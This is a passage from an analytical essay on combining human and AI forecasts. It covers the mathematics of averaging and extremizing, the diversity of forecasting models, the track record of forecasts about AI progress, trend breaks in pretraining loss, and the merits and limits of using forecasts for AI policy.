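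The two tests have different weaknesses, but both indicate that the best systems now forecast about as well as very good human forecasters on questions of this kind. HFC's models never came close to that level. A weight equal to that of four or eight *average* forecasters would therefore probably be too low for a leading system, although SAGE's numbers don't indicate the right weight.

### Choosing which forecasts to combine

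In Wilson's analysis of the summer tournament, every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten. The team of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals, about as far behind as the ten best bots had been in 2024.

A standard identity for squared error helps to explain this:

error of the average = average error of the members − spread of the members around their average

Suppose two forecasters give probabilities of 60% and 80%, and the event happens. Their squared errors are 0.16 and 0.04, which average 0.10. Each forecast is 10 points from their average of 70%, so the spread, meaning the average squared distance from that 70%, is 0.01. The squared error of the average forecast is 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09. Adding a forecaster who disagrees with the others therefore reduces the error of the average forecast, unless that forecaster's inaccuracy outweighs the benefit of the added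 spread.

The large team's drop to −12.08 suggests that many of the added bots were much weaker, and that their errors were too similar to cancel out. If all 274 bots had been equally good but made similar errors, adding more of them would eventually have stopped helping, but it should not have made the team worse. The team's average may also have been too cautious, as averages of many forecasts often are.

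SAGE's human data show the same benefit from selection. In a simulation with simple averages, the team dropped the least accurate people each time a batch of questions closed. This improved the Brier score from 0.397 to 0.376 while using only 61% of the forecasts. Deleting a similar number at random worsened the score slightly, to 0.402. When the team also limited the number of forecasts on popular questions, the score was 0.375 with 38% of the forecasts. Forecasters have to be selected on earlier questions, because the ten most accurate of 274 on any one set owe part of their ranking to luck.

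Forecasters should be selected for diversity as well as accuracy. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) tested every allowed way to divide five forecasts per question among five models, using 113 questions from an earlier Metaculus tournament. The best split took two forecasts from a small model trained specifically for forecasting and one each from Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Grok 4.

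Grok 4 ranked third on its own but was the hardest model to replace. The best combination without it scored about 1.7 points lower, on a scale where 50% forecasts earn 0 and perfect ones earn 100. Leaving out either GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro lowered the score by less than 0.1 points, because their forecasts were so similar that one could replace the other. Aitchison and colleagues, who work for the forecasting company Mantic, give no confidence intervals, and they chose the best combination on the same questions they used to score it. The exact split between models may differ on other questions, but the reason for mixing them does not depend on it.

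The same reasoning applies to people. If a human team and a bot team are equally accurate, averaging their forecasts multiplies the squared error by (1 + ρ)/2, where ρ is the correlation between their errors. A correlation of 0.8 would reduce the squared error by 10%, and a correlation of 0.3 would reduce it by 35%. Equal accuracy is therefore a reason to keep both, with about equal weights, unless they make nearly the same mistakes. Researchers can measure the correlation directly in tournaments where professionals and bots answer the same questions, as they do on Metaculus.

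## Can hybrid forecasts guide decisions about AI progress and risk?

People who make decisions about AI want to know how fast it will improve, what governments will do about it and how likely it is to cause a disaster. HFC did not study these questions, so its evidence applies best to the ones that resemble the questions it did study.

| Kind of AI question | Examples | Nearest match in HFC |
|---|---|---|
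| Measured quantities with an answer soon | Company revenue, computing power, benchmark scores | Exchange rates, oil prices, flu cases |
| One-off events | A new law, the release of a model | Elections, leaders' resignations, military attacks |
| Distant or unprecedented outcomes | Loss of human control over AI, a catastrophe | None, since every question closed within eight months |

### What HFC's models could cover

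About 45% of HFC's questions had a clear time series. For the rest, Benjamin and colleagues built special models of elections and resignations, reused the answers to similar past questions, and drew on a database of political events. These methods either covered very few questions or forecast badly. HFC therefore offers direct evidence about machine forecasts of measured quantities, but little about one-off events and none about catastrophes. Language models can attempt all three kinds of question, but the evidence that they forecast one-off events well comes from later tournaments.

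One of two lessons the SAGE team drew from its models' failures was to cover fewer questions but do it well. The team had tried to produce a machine forecast for as many questions as possible, which meant using data that fitted some of them poorly. The resulting forecasts tended to be extreme, and although some were excellent, more were very bad.

The other lesson was to check the data first, because faulty data caused most of the poor machine forecasts. The OECD and OPEC sometimes revise past figures when they publish new ones, and technical faults made some counts of armed conflict wrong. Someone usually had to rebuild a series by hand from its source to find such an error. The team had at first focused on choosing the right statistical model, which turned out to be easier.

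AI data have similar problems. The research group Epoch AI, in *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, first gave the year's best score on OSWorld, a test of computer use, as 66.3% and later corrected it to 72.6%. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, publishes a "time horizon" for models, which is the length of task, measured by how long a person needs, that a model can complete at a given success rate. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that plausible errors in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed their doubling time by less than 10%. A forecast of when models will reach a one-week horizon could therefore be off by 1.2 doubling times even if the forecast growth rate was sound. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving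 rapidly*, warn that measurement is getting harder.

SAGE also had to decide how much to trust each model before many questions had closed. It set its first weights by testing the models on past questions, then needed months to collect enough results for their ranking to settle. A rough calculation shows why. If one method beats another by 0.02 Brier points on average, and the difference varies between questions with a standard deviation of 0.2, it takes about 384 independent questions for the 95% margin of error to shrink to 0.02. HFC's second trial had 398 questions. AI forecasting has far fewer closed questions, many of them about closely related benchmarks, and developers replace their models every few months. For outcomes decades away, nobody can set weights from results because there are none yet.

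### How well have people forecast AI?

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 experts and superforecasters about threats to humanity and related trends. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores their forecasts on the first 38 of the 172 questions. The table gives the average probability each group gave to what AI later achieved.

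| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (reading long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four outcomes depended on the same rapid progress in language models, so the misses are closer to one error than to four independent ones. The forecasters were too optimistic about green technology, so they were not pessimistic about technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and neither individuals nor the group median beat a simple extrapolation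 of current trends. In HFC too, simple time-series models beat the average person.

More recent forecasts of AI were also mostly too low. Benjamin Todd reviewed 18 months of them in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Superforecasters and the public were furthest off, and experts did somewhat better. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue rate of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters expected METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate to reach three hours by the end of the year, but it did so in April. Todd himself predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by year-end, but it scored 94% by September.

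Todd found that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. Developments they expected in six months generally took six to 18 months. Company leaders can see unreleased models, which may explain part of their advantage, but they also have a commercial interest in high expectations. Todd's review is informal, and he chose which forecasts to include.

Forecasters seem to have underestimated even AI's progress at forecasting. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* describes a February 2026 survey of the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, which includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and superforecasters. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert by 2030. By July, the institute reported that AI had probably matched it. The forecasts could still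 prove right, since they were about beating the score rather than matching it, but the institute's own trend line, which pointed to November 2026, came closer.

Some other forecasts were accurate. In the survey that Epoch AI reviewed, the median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Todd notes that most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment so far. The survey's forecast for OSWorld was 60%, about 13 points too low, and its forecast for Cybench, a cybersecurity test, was 20 points too low. The largest errors seem to come from forecasts made more than a year ahead, because a small mistake about the growth rate can compound over that time.

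Todd gives two reasons for his errors. He assumed that AI would progress at a rate between the slower trend before 2024 and the faster one since, but it stayed on the faster one. He also thought about benchmark scores in percentage points, although a rise from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as one from 10% to 20%. Odds (the probability of success divided by the probability of failure) reflect this better, because both steps roughly double them.

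Even on the right scale, the forecast depends on which data are used. Before the 2025 survey, the best FrontierMath score was 2%, or 24% counting OpenAI's newly announced o3 model. If the odds grew by the same factor in 2026 as in 2025, the forecast for the end of 2026 would be 96% starting from 2%, but 60% starting from 24%. A forecaster would first have had to decide whether to include the o3 result.

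### When a trend breaks

Extrapolation also fails when the trend changes. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of its training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, by METR's Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), fitted two straight lines to this record. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. Extrapolating the old trend over six months gives a fall of 0.011, compared with 0.078 for the new one.

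A time-series model could not have predicted this, because nothing in the earlier values suggested it. It would also have adjusted slowly, since the series covers only 13 models over about four years.

People who knew what OpenAI was doing might have done better. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information largely explains the break. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and then released a model that its co-founder Greg Brockman described as two years of research paying off at once. Human forecasters, or language models that can search the news, could in principle add such context to a statistical forecast. However, gw explained the break after seeing the data, which is much easier than predicting it.

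The break may also matter less than it appears. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR estimates the acceleration at four to ten times, depending on how the lines are fitted, and two broad indices of AI capability show no matching break. Kaplan's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) points out that pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to solve problems and write code. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, though the post's author doubts this.

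### Errors that everyone shares

Combining forecasts removes errors that differ between forecasters, but it can't remove an error they all make. Suppose each forecast contains a shared error b and an individual error, and the individual errors are independent, average zero and have variance s². The expected squared error of the average of n forecasts is then

b² + s²/n

With b = 0.3 and s = 0.2, one forecaster has an expected squared error of 0.13. Averaging 100 forecasters reduces it to 0.0904, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.09.

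Extremizing helps when a crowd leans the right way but is too cautious, but it can make the error worse when most of the crowd has made the same mistake. A common method is to raise the odds to a power. Suppose a crowd gives 20% to something that then happens. Its loss on the 0-to-1 Brier scale is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Raising the odds to the power of 1.5 changes them from 0.25 to 0.125, a probability of 11%, and the loss rises to 0.79. If the event had not happened, extremizing would have reduced the loss from 0.04 to 0.01.

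SAGE's success with light extremizing is some evidence for extremizing only lightly. Applying this to AI is an inference, but the record above suggests waiting to extremize AI forecasts until enough similar questions have resolved to show that it helps.

Adding a language model's forecast to a crowd's helps only if the model doesn't share the crowd's error. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, reports that in summer 2026 top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that by the end of the year AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a short list of famous open problems in mathematics. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September, though formal validation could take years. Averaging the human and AI forecasts would still have given about 5%.

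It would be safer to keep a separate record of forecast accuracy for each kind of AI question, and estimate any correction from that, than to raise every forecast of AI progress. The FrontierMath forecast for 2025 needed no correction, and Todd's forecast for AI companies' revenue in 2026 may turn out too high. Some of the experts Alexander consulted also doubt that AI is unusually hard to forecast.

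### What would happen if a policy were adopted?

Policymakers often need conditional forecasts, which estimate how likely an outcome is if another event happens first. HFC provides little evidence about such forecasts because it scored forecasts of events rather than of the effects of policies.

Researchers have rarely tested language models on these questions. Alexander writes that the Forecasting Research Institute ran one such test around late 2025 and found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts he spoke to expected models to improve gradually but thought they were still behind top superforecasters. In November 2026 the institute was working on a new benchmark, with results a few months away.

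Even an accurate conditional forecast can mislead, because governments often adopt policies in response to the problem they want to solve. Suppose AI is equally likely to be in a dangerous or a safe phase. A government passes a safety law with 80% probability in the dangerous phase and 20% in the safe one. Without the law, the chance of a serious accident is 40% in the dangerous phase and 10% in the safe one, and the law halves both. The correct conditional forecasts are:

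- With the law: 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 5% = 17%
- Without the law: 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% = 16%

The law halves the risk of an accident, but it usually passes when the risk is already high, so it appears to make accidents slightly more likely. To estimate its effect, a forecaster has to compare cases with and without the law within the same phase.

Alexander suggests that language models could do this for many background conditions at once. Ten yes/no conditions give 1,024 combinations, which is far too many for a human team but manageable for a machine. However, the method works only if the list includes the conditions that matter, and nobody has published a test of the method.

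Testing is difficult because only one of the two paths actually happens. The institute is therefore using *Freeciv*, a strategy game in which researchers can return to a saved point, change one thing and replay from there many times. This would show whether models can tell causes from coincidences in the game, but the skill may not carry over to AI policy.

### The case for using forecasts in AI strategy

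Decisions about AI already depend on expectations about the future, and people can't check their expectations unless they write them down. Explicit probabilities can be scored and compared with the cost of acting. If a precaution costs $1 million and would prevent a $10 million loss, it is worth taking when the chance of the loss is above 10%. The two groups' averages from 2022, 9.7% and 24.6%, would lead to opposite decisions. If the precaution cost $500,000, the threshold would be 5% and both groups would support it. A forecast can therefore be far off and still lead to a good decision, and disagreement between forecasters matters most when their forecasts fall on opposite sides of the threshold.

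Machines also make it practical to follow many questions. In HFC, machine forecasts protected accuracy when few people answered a question, which directly supports this argument. Alexander notes that hiring a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, while prediction markets cover only questions of general interest. An AI safety organisation could ask language models about hundreds of specialised topics every week and have people review those where the forecast moved suddenly or the models disagreed. This use is an inference from HFC, and SAGE's experience with poor data suggests that the organisation should check its sources before adding more questions.

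Forecasts could also provide early warning. Pachocki has proposed that AI companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, and not cross each one until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Measurements would determine when a company has reached a limit, but forecasters could estimate how long it has to prepare for the next one.

### The case against

Forecasters get almost no feedback on the risks that matter most. Suppose one forecaster puts the annual chance of an AI catastrophe at 1% and another at 0.1%. Ten years without a catastrophe would be 90% likely if the first were right and 99% likely if the second were, so such a decade would be little evidence of which forecaster was more accurate. Yet the first estimate would justify spending ten times as much on prevention.

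In its 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on short-term questions and their estimates of long-term risks. Because equally accurate forecasters disagreed about catastrophe, choosing the best short-term forecasters would not have shown whose risk estimates to trust. Good tournament scores probably don't show whether to trust a language model's estimates of long-term risks either.

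Forecasts can also change what they predict. If a warning leads a government to prevent an accident, the forecast will look wrong even though it was useful. A prediction that a rival is about to build a powerful system could lead a company to cut safety testing and so increase the risk. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) worries about highly accurate forecasts from systems that the world's most powerful companies control. The concern is greater for forecasts about AI, since those companies would profit more from some answers than others. Harford also argues that much of the value of forecasting comes from making experts and decision-makers think through possible futures together, which an organisation misses if it only reads the machine's forecast.

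If many organisations rely on the same few models, they will make the same mistakes at the same time. SAGE's designers worried that people who trusted the models too much would stop contributing what they knew. HFC's forecasters mostly stayed close to their own views, so this was probably not a serious problem there, but people now seem to give AI advice more weight. A government, an AI company and an outside watchdog could each believe its view was independent when all three had used similar models. Collecting human forecasts before anyone sees the machine forecasts would reduce this problem, as long as people had not already formed their views with the same models.

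These objections are weakest for forecasts of quantities that will soon be measured, because users can find out within months whether to trust the forecasts. One way to extend that advantage to distant risks is to forecast measurable steps toward them, such as how much AI research models can do unaided. But someone still has to judge how each step relates to the danger. When OpenAI published its loss data, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked, in a comment quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss. Even a perfect forecast of the loss curve would therefore not have shown what the models would be able to do.
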